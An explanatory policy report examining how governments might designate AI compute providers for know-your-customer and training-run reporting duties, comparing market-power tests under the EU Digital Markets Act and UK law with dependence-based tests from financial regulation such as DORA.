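# Designating AI compute providers for oversight, and the market-concentration tests that could identify them

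## How AI compute is supplied and what designating a provider would mean

Computing power, or "compute", is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Many developers rent that hardware instead of buying it. The firms that rent it out, known as compute providers, are general cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), specialist chip-rental companies such as CoreWeave and, recently, one or two developers with spare capacity.

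Some researchers want governments to place duties on the companies that rent out machines for AI training, as well as on the developers who use them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these providers with airlines, which must check who their passengers are, and with banks, which must keep records and act against money laundering. A government that takes this approach must choose which providers to cover. One way is designation, a formal decision that gives a named firm duties that other firms do not have. Competition authorities already designate large technology firms, partly on the basis of their market position. Whether a similar test would identify the providers that matter for AI oversight is an open question, and the answer depends first on how AI compute is supplied.

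### From chip design to developer

The supply chain for AI compute begins with the firms that design AI chips, of which Nvidia is by far the largest. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by rated speed. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. AMD sells chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Huawei has become the main source of AI computing power inside China.

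Nearly all the American chip designers depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC had a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9%, according to the same market researcher's figures, reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. The 72.5% figure covers contract-made chips of every kind, including those for phones and televisions. Market shares further down the supply chain also depend on which products are counted.

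Finished chips go to firms that install them in data centres. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud and data-centre firms, accounted for $60.1 billion of this, and AI clouds, industry and other enterprises for $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Ownership has grown more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

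Four of those five owners also sell cloud services on a large scale, while Meta has built mainly for itself. Synergy Research Group calculated that AWS had 26% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). Oracle followed with 4% and CoreWeave with 2% (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, 2026). CoreWeave is a neocloud, a specialist firm that mainly rents out AI chips. Other neoclouds include Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale.

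These cloud percentages are a poor guide to who hosts AI training. They also cover ordinary business computing, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of the total. They also include firms that sell access to software platforms running on other companies' hardware. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered Synergy's top ten in the same quarter (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*), although its cloud partners own virtually all the compute it uses.

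Developers are at the end of the supply chain. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates of compute for five of the largest developers at the end of 2025, covering both training and running models.

| Developer | Compute, million H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's own chips |
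| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave joined in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta's own chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Mostly chips that its parent, SpaceX, owns |

The numbers for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain. Neither parent company publishes how it divides its computing capacity between frontier models and advertising, search and recommendations, so Epoch AI has to guess the split from scattered remarks and analysts' estimates.

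### Renting, self-supply and dedicated capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing power, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and SpaceXAI mainly rely on self-supply, meaning that a company uses computing power it owns. Self-supplied compute is not sold, so it has no price or outside customer and does not count toward any company's share of cloud sales. Meta, for example, owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but was not a cloud company.

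Long-term dedicated contracts fall between the two. The clearest example is Project Rainier, an Indiana campus that Amazon had filled with about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or predominant user. Although the contract is formally a rental, no other developer can rent those machines, so they do little to widen anyone else's choice of supplier. Amazon still owns the hardware, and for oversight its ownership may matter more than who can rent the machines.

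Contracts for dedicated capacity do not always bind the parties for long. Epoch AI cites one industry analyst who regards five-year cloud contracts as typical. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. By November its commitments to SpaceX had reached as much as $120.5 billion, on terms that extend into 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). But either party can leave on 90 days' notice once the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027.

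Several firms have more than one role. SpaceX trains its own models at Colossus and rents out spare capacity. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models, supplies Anthropic, and has agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. A regulator could not permanently classify each of these firms as either a "provider" or a "developer". Heim and colleagues extend the term "compute provider" to firms that mostly supply themselves, so that a developer cannot escape a duty by describing its usage as internal. The narrower meaning, a firm that supplies others, is more useful for market tests because only supply to others creates a market to measure.

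### How to measure a training run

In a training run, chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. The size of a run is usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100 chips and about twice as many FLOP to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the threshold that had emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny, while the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

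Total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in US export controls, describes how fast a chip can work. It is the chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPPs of all the chips in a data centre can be added together, so one with 100,000 H100s has a total of about 1.6 billion. At full rated speed, those chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under six days. Real runs take longer because no large cluster sustains its rated speed.

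TPP is a property of the data centre, so the owner can calculate it before any customers arrive. The provider can learn the FLOP total, which describes one customer's job, only by measuring usage over time or asking the customer.

### Two meanings of "chokepoint"

In competition law, a firm's market share is its part of the sales or capacity in a market. The relevant market is the products and geographical area within which competition between suppliers limits their prices. Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or to exclude rivals, without losing so much business that the attempt fails. A large share is evidence of market power, but weaker evidence where new firms can enter quickly.

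Writers on AI policy often call compute a chokepoint. The word can mean that a firm has the economic power to raise prices or exclude rivals. It can also mean that a firm is positioned to see how customers use an input, or to stop them from using it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both kinds of reason together when it explains why compute suits verification. Compute is physical and hard to hide, an owner can withhold it, officials can count it, and few companies have it. Belfield similarly compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each controlled product has between 6 and 59 worldwide. In both arguments, concentration is useful because a regulator's job is easier with few firms to deal with, whether or not those firms could overcharge anyone.

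Colossus 1 shows that the two meanings can apply to different companies. Nvidia supplied the chips and earns a gross margin of about 75%, which is consistent with considerable market power, though a high margin can also come from a better product. But Nvidia does not run the machines after selling the chips, and the sale does not let it monitor who is training what. SpaceX has only about 3% of cloud infrastructure revenue, too little to dictate prices across that market, but it owns the site. It knows which customer is paying, can observe how heavily the chips are used, and could switch them off.

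Designers could build monitoring features into future chips, which would give a firm like Nvidia some of the visibility it now lacks. The UN board expects sophisticated versions to take a few years to develop and install, and reports that some experts doubt they would work at all between rival states. SpaceX would also look much stronger if the market were defined more narrowly. Its 3% is a share of all cloud services, but very few sellers can supply a developer that needs 200,000 modern chips in one place soon.

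### The duties, the law and the four positions

The two duties at issue are know-your-customer (KYC) checks and training-run reporting. The KYC duty requires a provider to verify who a customer is and who owns it, keep records and act on warning signs. A training-run report notifies a regulator that a customer is training, or plans to train, a model above a set size. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 provided for both duties, but only for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to domestic customers at the frontier of AI development. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

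Proposals differ over who should file the notice and what follows from it. The UN board outlines an arrangement in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider confirms the notice before releasing any large amount of compute. Belfield also proposes advance notice by the developer, and adds anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres so that auditors could spot undeclared runs. KYC is less demanding than either, since it requires identity checks when a customer signs up and while the account lasts, whereas a training-run report requires somebody to measure or predict the size of a particular job.

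All of these duties rely on the provider's position, and none requires market power. A neocloud with a 2% share can check a customer's passport as well as AWS can. A regulator who wants to designate providers by market power therefore needs a further argument for why that test should determine who has these duties.

No law yet appears to assign AI oversight duties by a market-concentration test, though an obscure national statute could be an exception. The best-known AI rules, the 2023 order and the EU's AI Act, base duties on the amount of compute used in a training run. Competition law does designate firms by their market position, and EU and UK authorities have examined cloud companies on that basis, but the remedies concern fair dealing with customers and rivals. Researchers have also treated the subjects separately. Heim and colleagues mention the American and British competition inquiries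 in a footnote, say they expect oversight duties to have limited effects on competition, and leave the detailed analysis to others. Belfield lists antitrust among the kinds of regulation he does not discuss. Assigning AI oversight duties by a concentration test would join two bodies of law that have so far developed separately, and a market definition drawn up to study prices would also have to serve a safety purpose.

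Four positions compete over how to choose the providers:

- Designate by market power: place the duties on firms whose share or strength in a compute market passes a legal test.
- Designate by replaceability: place them on firms whose customers could not readily get equivalent compute elsewhere, whatever those firms' share of sales.
- Bind every provider above a compute threshold: apply the duties automatically to any firm with enough hardware, or any job of sufficient size, and name nobody.
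- Do not regulate through providers: put the duties on AI developers themselves, or do without them.

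## The case for designating providers with market power

A government that wants some compute providers to check their customers and report large training runs could devise its own way of choosing them, or borrow one from competition law, which already has a procedure for singling out powerful technology firms. In one well-developed example, the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to designate large technology firms as "gatekeepers". Lawmakers did not write the DMA for AI training. The case for borrowing from it is that designation has practical strengths an AI regulator would also want.

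At the end of 2025, the EU had only seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), responsible for 23 services in total, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Ownership of AI compute is similarly concentrated, with five companies holding most of it. An authority can learn how the data centres and contracts of so few firms work, but it would struggle to do that for every company that rents out chips.

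Designation comes with strong powers. Under the European Union law, the Commission can demand data, algorithms and information about testing from any firm, along with explanations of them. Its inspectors can enter premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff, and they can bring outside experts. A firm that supplies misleading information can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. A gatekeeper that breaches its main duties can be fined up to 10%, or 20% if it repeats a similar breach within eight years. An AI regulator with similar powers could obtain the usage logs, contracts and engineers' explanations it would need to establish whether a customer had used 100,000 chips for one undeclared training run.

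Designation also places duties on firms that can afford them. Every gatekeeper must have a compliance department that is independent of its operations and reports directly to the company's management body. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty has similar fixed costs, because staff must trace who owns each customer, keep the files and decide which warning signs to act on. Amazon can spread those costs over far more sales than a small neocloud can.

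These are reasons for choosing big firms, which a regulator could identify without measuring market power. Market power matters more directly when a duty annoys customers. A provider that asks a developer how large its next training run will be may lose the business to a competitor that does not ask. If the developer cannot easily leave, the provider can insist on an answer. The argument is weaker for the largest developers, which have bargaining power of their own. Anthropic, for example, rents compute from at least four suppliers. The argument also loses its force if the law binds every provider, since the developer then cannot avoid the question by switching.

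Finally, firms have already tested the designation procedure in court. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged its designation in the EU's General Court, lost, and has appealed. Apple and Meta have cases pending. Opera, which makes a web browser, is suing because the Commission chose not to designate Microsoft for its Edge browser. Before designating a firm after an investigation, the Commission must disclose its preliminary findings, give the firm access to its file and hear the firm's reply. A new AI law that copied these steps could draw on the case law from these challenges.

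### How the DMA selects a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper must provide at least one of ten kinds of "core platform service", which include search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing. The firm must meet all three requirements in Article 3(1). Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds for each requirement, and a firm that reaches them is presumed to meet that requirement.

| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption |
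|---|---|
| The firm has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Its service is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU |
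| Its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably will be | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three years |

A firm that meets every numerical threshold has two months to tell the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The firm can send a rebuttal with its notice, arguing that it does not meet the underlying requirements even though it meets the thresholds. Apple did this in November 2025 for its advertising service and Apple Maps. The Commission agreed in February 2026 that neither was an important gateway.

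A firm can also have a service removed from the list. Meta took business users off Marketplace, its classified advertising service, and then asked the European Commission to remove it. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024 and removed it in April 2025, the first such removal. The law allows this kind of change but forbids a firm to split up a service to stay below the thresholds. An AI law would need a similar rule, because a provider could otherwise divide a large cluster among several subsidiaries.

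Article 3(8) provides a second route for firms that meet the three requirements but miss one or more of the numbers. The Commission conducts a market investigation and weighs whichever of these factors are relevant:

- the firm's size, operations and position
- how many business users and end users it has
- network effects and advantages from data
- economies of scale and scope
- lock-in, including the cost of switching
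- a conglomerate structure or vertical integration, meaning that the firm operates at several stages of the same supply chain
- other structural features of the business or service.

The Commission must also consider foreseeable developments. Neither route to designation has a market-share threshold, and Article 3 does not require the Commission to define a relevant market. "Designation by market power" is therefore a slightly loose description of the DMA, although lock-in and an entrenched position are signs of market power.

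### Why AWS and Azure miss the numbers

Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services, and the size test applies to the whole corporate group. Their cloud businesses still fall short of the thresholds. The Commission's announcements do not specify which threshold they miss, but the most likely reason is how the DMA counts users.

An annex to the European Union law sets out how to count users for each kind of service. For a search engine, anyone who types a query during the month is an active end user. For cloud computing, an end user must have engaged with the provider's own cloud services in return for some kind of payment. A person who watches a film from a streaming company that runs on AWS is dealing with the streaming company, so on a natural reading does not count. Business users are those that provide cloud services hosted on the provider's infrastructure, so a manufacturer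 that only keeps its accounts on Azure may not count as one. Under these definitions, a cloud provider can be essential to thousands of organisations and still have far fewer than 45 million end users.

The mismatch would be worse for AI training. Despite its many chips, Project Rainier adds only one customer to the count if Anthropic is its only user, and so does Colossus 1. A user count gives a customer with a small test website the same weight as one training a frontier model. The DMA's concept of a gateway also fits training hosts poorly. It requires a service to connect businesses with their own customers, whereas a training host matters because it connects developers with chips.

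### The investigation of AWS and Azure

The Commission turned to the qualitative route on 18 November 2025. *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (European Commission, 2025) announced one investigation of AWS, one of Azure, and a third into whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud sector. *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act* (Kirkwood, 2025) pointed out that European leaders were meeting in Berlin that day for a summit on digital sovereignty. Concern about dependence on American firms was part of the political background, though it is not one of the three legal requirements.

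The European Commission announced its preliminary findings on 25 June 2026 in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), which described AWS and Azure as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and proposed to designate both. For the impact requirement, the Commission cited the two groups' existing gatekeeper status. It also said that both cloud services had significant turnover and that their capacity and investment seemed to have far outpaced competitors'. Both had large, entrenched user bases and appeared to benefit from lock-in, high switching costs and a wide range of connected products. Their leading positions over many years supported the finding of durability.

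The Commission also found that the two firms' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand that AI creates. These findings concern how ordinary businesses choose a cloud provider. A company might prefer Azure because it offers OpenAI's models, for example, but that is little evidence of where OpenAI trains them. The findings on capacity and investment are more useful for AI oversight because training needs capacity, although the Commission was considering capacity for cloud services of every kind.

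Amazon objected that the findings ignored the range of cloud services available. According to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'*, a spokesperson argued that AWS faces healthy competition, that customers have more choice and lower prices than ever, and that designation could deter investment. AWS also complained that designation would overlap with the EU's Data Act, which already regulates switching between clouds.

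Competition regulation and AI oversight overlap, but only partly. From 12 January 2027 the Data Act will ban the fees that cloud companies charge customers for switching, according to TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*. OVHcloud, a European competitor, replied that leaving would still be difficult because of proprietary data formats, applications built around one provider's services and staff trained on a single system. An AI regulator need not take a side in this dispute, because cheaper switching would not reveal who was training a model.

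Microsoft's objection matters more for AI. Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* that Microsoft argued the Commission had overlooked the growing importance of Google Cloud and Google's Gemini AI services. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* quotes Microsoft as saying the preliminary view "risks tilting the market in an unhealthy direction". Microsoft has an obvious interest in seeing a rival bound by the same rules, but a safety regulator that copied the Commission's proposed cloud list would omit Google, the largest single owner of AI chips. Alphabet's existing gatekeeper status doesn't cover Google Cloud, because the Commission designates particular services and has not investigated that one.

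The Commission had not issued its final decision by 4 December 2026. In early October it had a draft decision and planned to designate AWS and Azure in November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stan (2026) in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. On 30 November, two unnamed people expected the decision within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. They said AWS and Azure would face new conditions as well as the existing duties, but gave no details of the new conditions. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* suggested that news could come as soon as the new year. It put the two firms' combined share of the European cloud market at 55%.

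The Commission has missed both targets in Article 17, which are to issue preliminary findings within six months and finish within twelve. The findings took just over seven months, and the twelve months ended on 18 November 2026 without a decision. The investigations can continue because the law requires only that the Commission "endeavour" to meet the dates. Firms have six months to comply once designated, so a decision in December would take full effect in June 2027, about 19 months after the investigations began.

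An investigation under the DMA is slow for AI compute. When the investigations opened, SpaceX was not yet one of Anthropic's suppliers. Six months later, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from it. A safety regulator that had begun a similar inquiry in November 2025 would have had to revise its list of candidate providers halfway through. Designation by numerical thresholds is much faster, taking about four months from the day a firm reaches them if everyone uses the full time allowed. An AI law modelled on the DMA would do better to rely mainly on thresholds and keep the long investigation for disputed cases.

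### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

British law has a test closer to the ordinary sense of market power. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The activity must be linked to the UK, and the firm's group must have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

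The CMA must then look at least five years ahead and find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity. It must also find that the firm has a position of strategic significance, on at least one of four grounds: the firm's size or scale in the activity, the number of other businesses that use it, the firm's ability to extend its power into other activities, or its influence over how other businesses behave. The test has no minimum number of users, so a cloud company with a few very large customers could qualify. An investigation normally takes up to nine months, and a designation lasts five years.

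The DMA gives each gatekeeper a largely standard set of obligations, while the CMA writes "conduct requirements" for each designated firm. Tailored duties would suit AI oversight, because a firm that rents out whole data centres would need different reporting rules from one that rents chips by the hour. By the end of October 2025 the CMA had designated Google for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

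Cloud services seemed likely to follow. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023, and an inquiry group reached its final decision on 31 July 2025. The group examined cloud infrastructure in general, not AI training specifically, and found that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power. Customers rarely switched, partly because of technical barriers and fees for moving data out. The group also found that Microsoft's licensing terms for its own software put competing cloud providers at a disadvantage. It recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating both firms for strategic market status.

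On 31 March 2026 the CMA accepted commitments instead of opening those investigations. The UK therefore has a detailed finding that two cloud companies hold market power but has designated neither for cloud.

This can be a sensible result for competition policy, because an authority may reasonably decide that months of formal proceedings would add little if firms will change the practices that trouble their customers. But it would be a poor result for an AI regulator whose powers depended on designation, since the regulator would have had no cloud company to supervise, for reasons unrelated to whether anyone was training dangerous models. Any scheme that attaches safety duties to a competition authority's list also lets that authority control when the duties start, and it will set its priorities by its own mandate.

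### Whether laws on fair competition can carry safety duties

Neither the EU nor the UK could add AI safety duties under these laws as they stand. Article 1(1) of the EU law gives its purpose as "contestable and fair markets", meaning broadly that rivals can challenge the leading firms and that those firms cannot exploit the businesses that depend on them. Article 12 lets the Commission update the duties only to address practices that limit contestability or are unfair, which does not include a provider's failure to ask who is training a model on its chips.

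Article 36(1) also allows the Commission to use the information it collects under the DMA only for the purposes of the DMA. If its inspectors found signs of an undeclared training run while examining AWS's contracts, they could not simply pass the evidence to an AI regulator. Article 10 mentions public security only as a ground for excusing a gatekeeper from a duty.

Under Article 1(5) of the DMA, a member state cannot pass a law requiring every cloud gatekeeper to carry out KYC checks. Member states may regulate gatekeepers on matters outside the DMA, but the obligation must not result from the firm's status as a gatekeeper. Germany, for instance, could require KYC checks from every cloud company above a certain size, which would probably include AWS, but it could not impose them on AWS because the Commission had designated it. The rule restricts national governments, so the EU's own legislature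 could still tie KYC checks to gatekeeper status in a new regulation.

British law has a similar limit. The CMA's conduct requirements must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Transparency here is meant to benefit the firm's users. The CMA could make a designated cloud company explain its terms more clearly to customers, but a duty to report those customers to the government would be hard to fit under any of the three aims.

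These objections rule out reusing the existing statutes, but a legislature could pass a new one that copies their method. Much of the DMA would transfer with little change: the duty to notify, the right of rebuttal, the hearing, the inspections and the fines. The new statute could also keep the rule that the Commission lists the particular services for which a firm is a gatekeeper. A regulator could then impose duties on Google's TPU rentals without also taking responsibility for its search engine. Article 17(4), under which the Commission may impose only some of the duties on a firm whose position is not yet entrenched, could be adapted for a fast-growing neocloud.

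Other parts would need replacing.

| Part of the DMA | What an AI law would need instead |
|---|---|
| The purpose is contestable and fair markets | A purpose that covers risks from advanced AI |
| The service is a gateway between businesses and end users | The service gives developers access to large-scale compute |
| User numbers create the presumption | Installed capacity, such as total processing performance (TPP), creates it |
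| The law covers services offered to users in the EU | The law also covers training elsewhere that affects the EU, or other countries pass matching laws |
| The authority may use information only for DMA purposes | The authority may share information with AI regulators |

Geography may be the hardest of these problems to solve. The DMA applies to American firms when they serve users in the EU. Colossus 1, Project Rainier and their tenant, Anthropic, are all in the United States. An EU law with the same scope as the DMA could bind Amazon's European cloud business without giving regulators any information about either site. The United States is better placed to reach the sites, but it has no general equivalent of the DMA to use as a model.

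Each replacement also removes some of the market-power test. If a provider's total TPP creates the presumption of designation, the law is effectively a compute threshold with a right of appeal, and market power matters only in disputed cases. In those cases, the regulator would have to decide whether lock-in and durability are relevant to safety at all. Lock-in arguably is, since a provider can question customers more closely when they cannot easily leave. Turnover from office software or online shopping is some evidence of a firm's ability to pay for compliance, but very little evidence of what its chips are used for.

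Competition law also aims to change the conditions that justify designation. The DMA's rules on interoperability and data portability, like the Data Act's ban on switching fees, make it easier for customers to move. This helps smaller providers, but it also makes it easier for a developer to leave a designated provider for one that asks fewer questions. If the rules succeed, a designated firm may lose its entrenched position, and the Commission may then remove it from the list at one of its three-yearly reviews, even if it still hosts some of the world's largest training runs. A safety law would therefore need its own test for removal, based on what the provider still hosts.

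## The case for designating providers that others cannot replace

Another view is that a regulator should care more about whether developers could manage without a provider than about whether the provider could raise its prices. SpaceX has a small share of the cloud market, so most tests of market power would not identify it, but a test of dependence could if Anthropic had no ready replacement for Colossus 1.

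Financial regulation offers a working model. Many banks run important systems on the same few cloud services, so a failure at one supplier could disrupt all of them at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring this risk in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a small number of providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The EU and the UK have since given financial regulators authority over some non-financial technology companies.

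### How the EU chooses critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, three European Supervisory Authorities (one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets) jointly designate "critical" suppliers of information and communications technology. Article 31 of the law, which Advisera's *Article 31* reproduces, gives them four criteria:

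- the effect that a large-scale failure of the supplier would have on financial services, given the number of its financial customers and the value of their assets
- the importance of those customers to the financial system
- how far financial firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier is to replace, because customers lack "real alternatives, even partial" or would struggle to move their data and workloads.

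Market share appears only under the last criterion, as one possible reason why customers lack alternatives. Other possible reasons include a small number of suppliers and complex proprietary technology. A supplier can therefore be critical without a large share, and the authorities do not have to show that it could overcharge anyone.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns the criteria into a two-step assessment. A supplier must first pass all of the numerical tests below, in which "categories" are types of financial firm, such as banks or insurers.

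| What the authorities measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Reach | The supplier supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in at least one category, and those customers hold 10% or more of the category's assets |
| Important banks | Its customers include one bank of global systemic importance, or three of other systemic importance, or one of the latter with an especially high official score |
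| Other important firms | Its customers include one systemic exchange, clearing house or similar institution, or three other systemic firms |
| Difficulty of replacement | For 10% or more of the firms in a category, either no other supplier has the required capacity or moving the service would be "highly difficult" |

In the second step, the authorities judge how badly losing the service would affect customers, how critical the service is to them, how much those customers depend on one another, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider the supplier's subcontractors.

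DORA requires a supplier to have both wide reach and few substitutes, because financial authorities want to prevent failures that spread through the system. A company that nobody could replace would still fail the first step if it served only 5% of the firms in every category. An AI regulator could drop the reach requirement if it thought that one developer's training run was important enough on its own.

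The capacity test would transfer to AI more easily. Under this test, a provider is replaceable only if another company sells the same service and has enough capacity to take over the work. A neocloud with 5,000 free chips competes with AWS for many customers, but it could not replace AWS for a developer that needs 200,000.

The first designations came on 18 November 2025. The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) from ESMA, the securities markets authority, contains 19 companies. The cloud providers include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The list also includes the data centre operators Equinix and InterXion, telecoms companies, IT consultancies and financial data firms such as Bloomberg, but no neoclouds.

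On the same day, the European Commission opened Digital Markets Act investigations of AWS and Azure, but not Google Cloud. The EU's dependence test had therefore identified a major AI host that its competition inquiry excluded. This is some evidence that the choice of test matters, although the financial authorities were measuring banks' use of Google Cloud and had no reason to consider its role in AI training.

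Data-centre operators such as Equinix and InterXion often supply the building, power and cooling while their customers install their own servers. Such an operator may be very hard to replace and still know little about the computing its customers do. A regulator that wants reports on training runs would have to designate the company that runs the chips, even if only the data-centre operator has no substitute.

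The selection process can also miss companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) argued that some unlisted suppliers could meet the criteria, and pointed to an outage on the day the list appeared. An unlisted supplier can apply for designation, and the application rules reproduced by Springlex (2025) require it to assess how replaceable each of its services is, with market share as one input. An AI regulator could use the same self-assessment, but probably few providers would volunteer for duties that might drive customers away.

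### The British regime

The UK test is shorter. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, can designate a company as a "critical third party" if it believes that a failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. Neither factor explicitly covers whether customers can replace the provider, but this matters indirectly because a failure does less damage when they can switch quickly.

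The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the financial regulators and expects to take about six months over each one. The company normally has three of those months to make its case. Parliament neither debates nor approves the designation. The regulators also review the list and can recommend removing a company. A regime based on dependence needs this option because dependence can end when customers move to other providers.

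Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* noted that an outage at a major cloud supplier affected numerous financial firms in October 2025. The following January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the government to designate AI and cloud providers critical to finance. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations, Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle, which took effect on 13 July 2026.

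Less than four months earlier, the Competition and Markets Authority had chosen not to investigate AWS and Microsoft for strategic market status in cloud services. The Treasury could designate both because it did not need to define a market or show market power. But the dependence test was also slow to produce a result. The first designations took effect about three years after Parliament created the regime in 2023.

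On 17 November 2026, the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The new group includes specialists in payments and investment software, which would be unlikely to appear on a list of powerful technology companies.

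Form3, a payment processor, also shows how dependence can move along a supply chain. Its chief legal officer said that it runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue when one of them fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Form3 can therefore replace any one cloud company more easily, but banks still can't replace Form3 any more easily. A regulator that looked only at the owners of the hardware would miss Form3, even though those banks rely on it directly.

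### Measuring an AI developer's dependence

An AI version of these tests would need to measure how many large developers rely on a provider, what share of their training it hosts, how long they would take to switch to another provider, and how much spare capacity its rivals have.

Counting developers is the easiest method, but DORA's 10% threshold would be almost meaningless here because a single customer makes up at least 10% of a category of ten or fewer developers. A provider could meet the threshold by renting a few hundred chips to one of them. The regulator would do better to weight developers by how much compute they use. On Epoch AI's estimates for five of the largest developers at the end of 2025, a provider that supplied half of Anthropic's compute would have accounted for just under 10% of the five developers' combined compute.

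A regulator would also have to separate training from the everyday running of models. A provider that handles millions of chatbot queries may be essential to a developer's revenue without hosting any of its training. Annual averages could also mislead. If a developer used a data centre for one three-month training run and then used it to serve customers, the provider might host only a modest share of the year's computing but all of the most important run.

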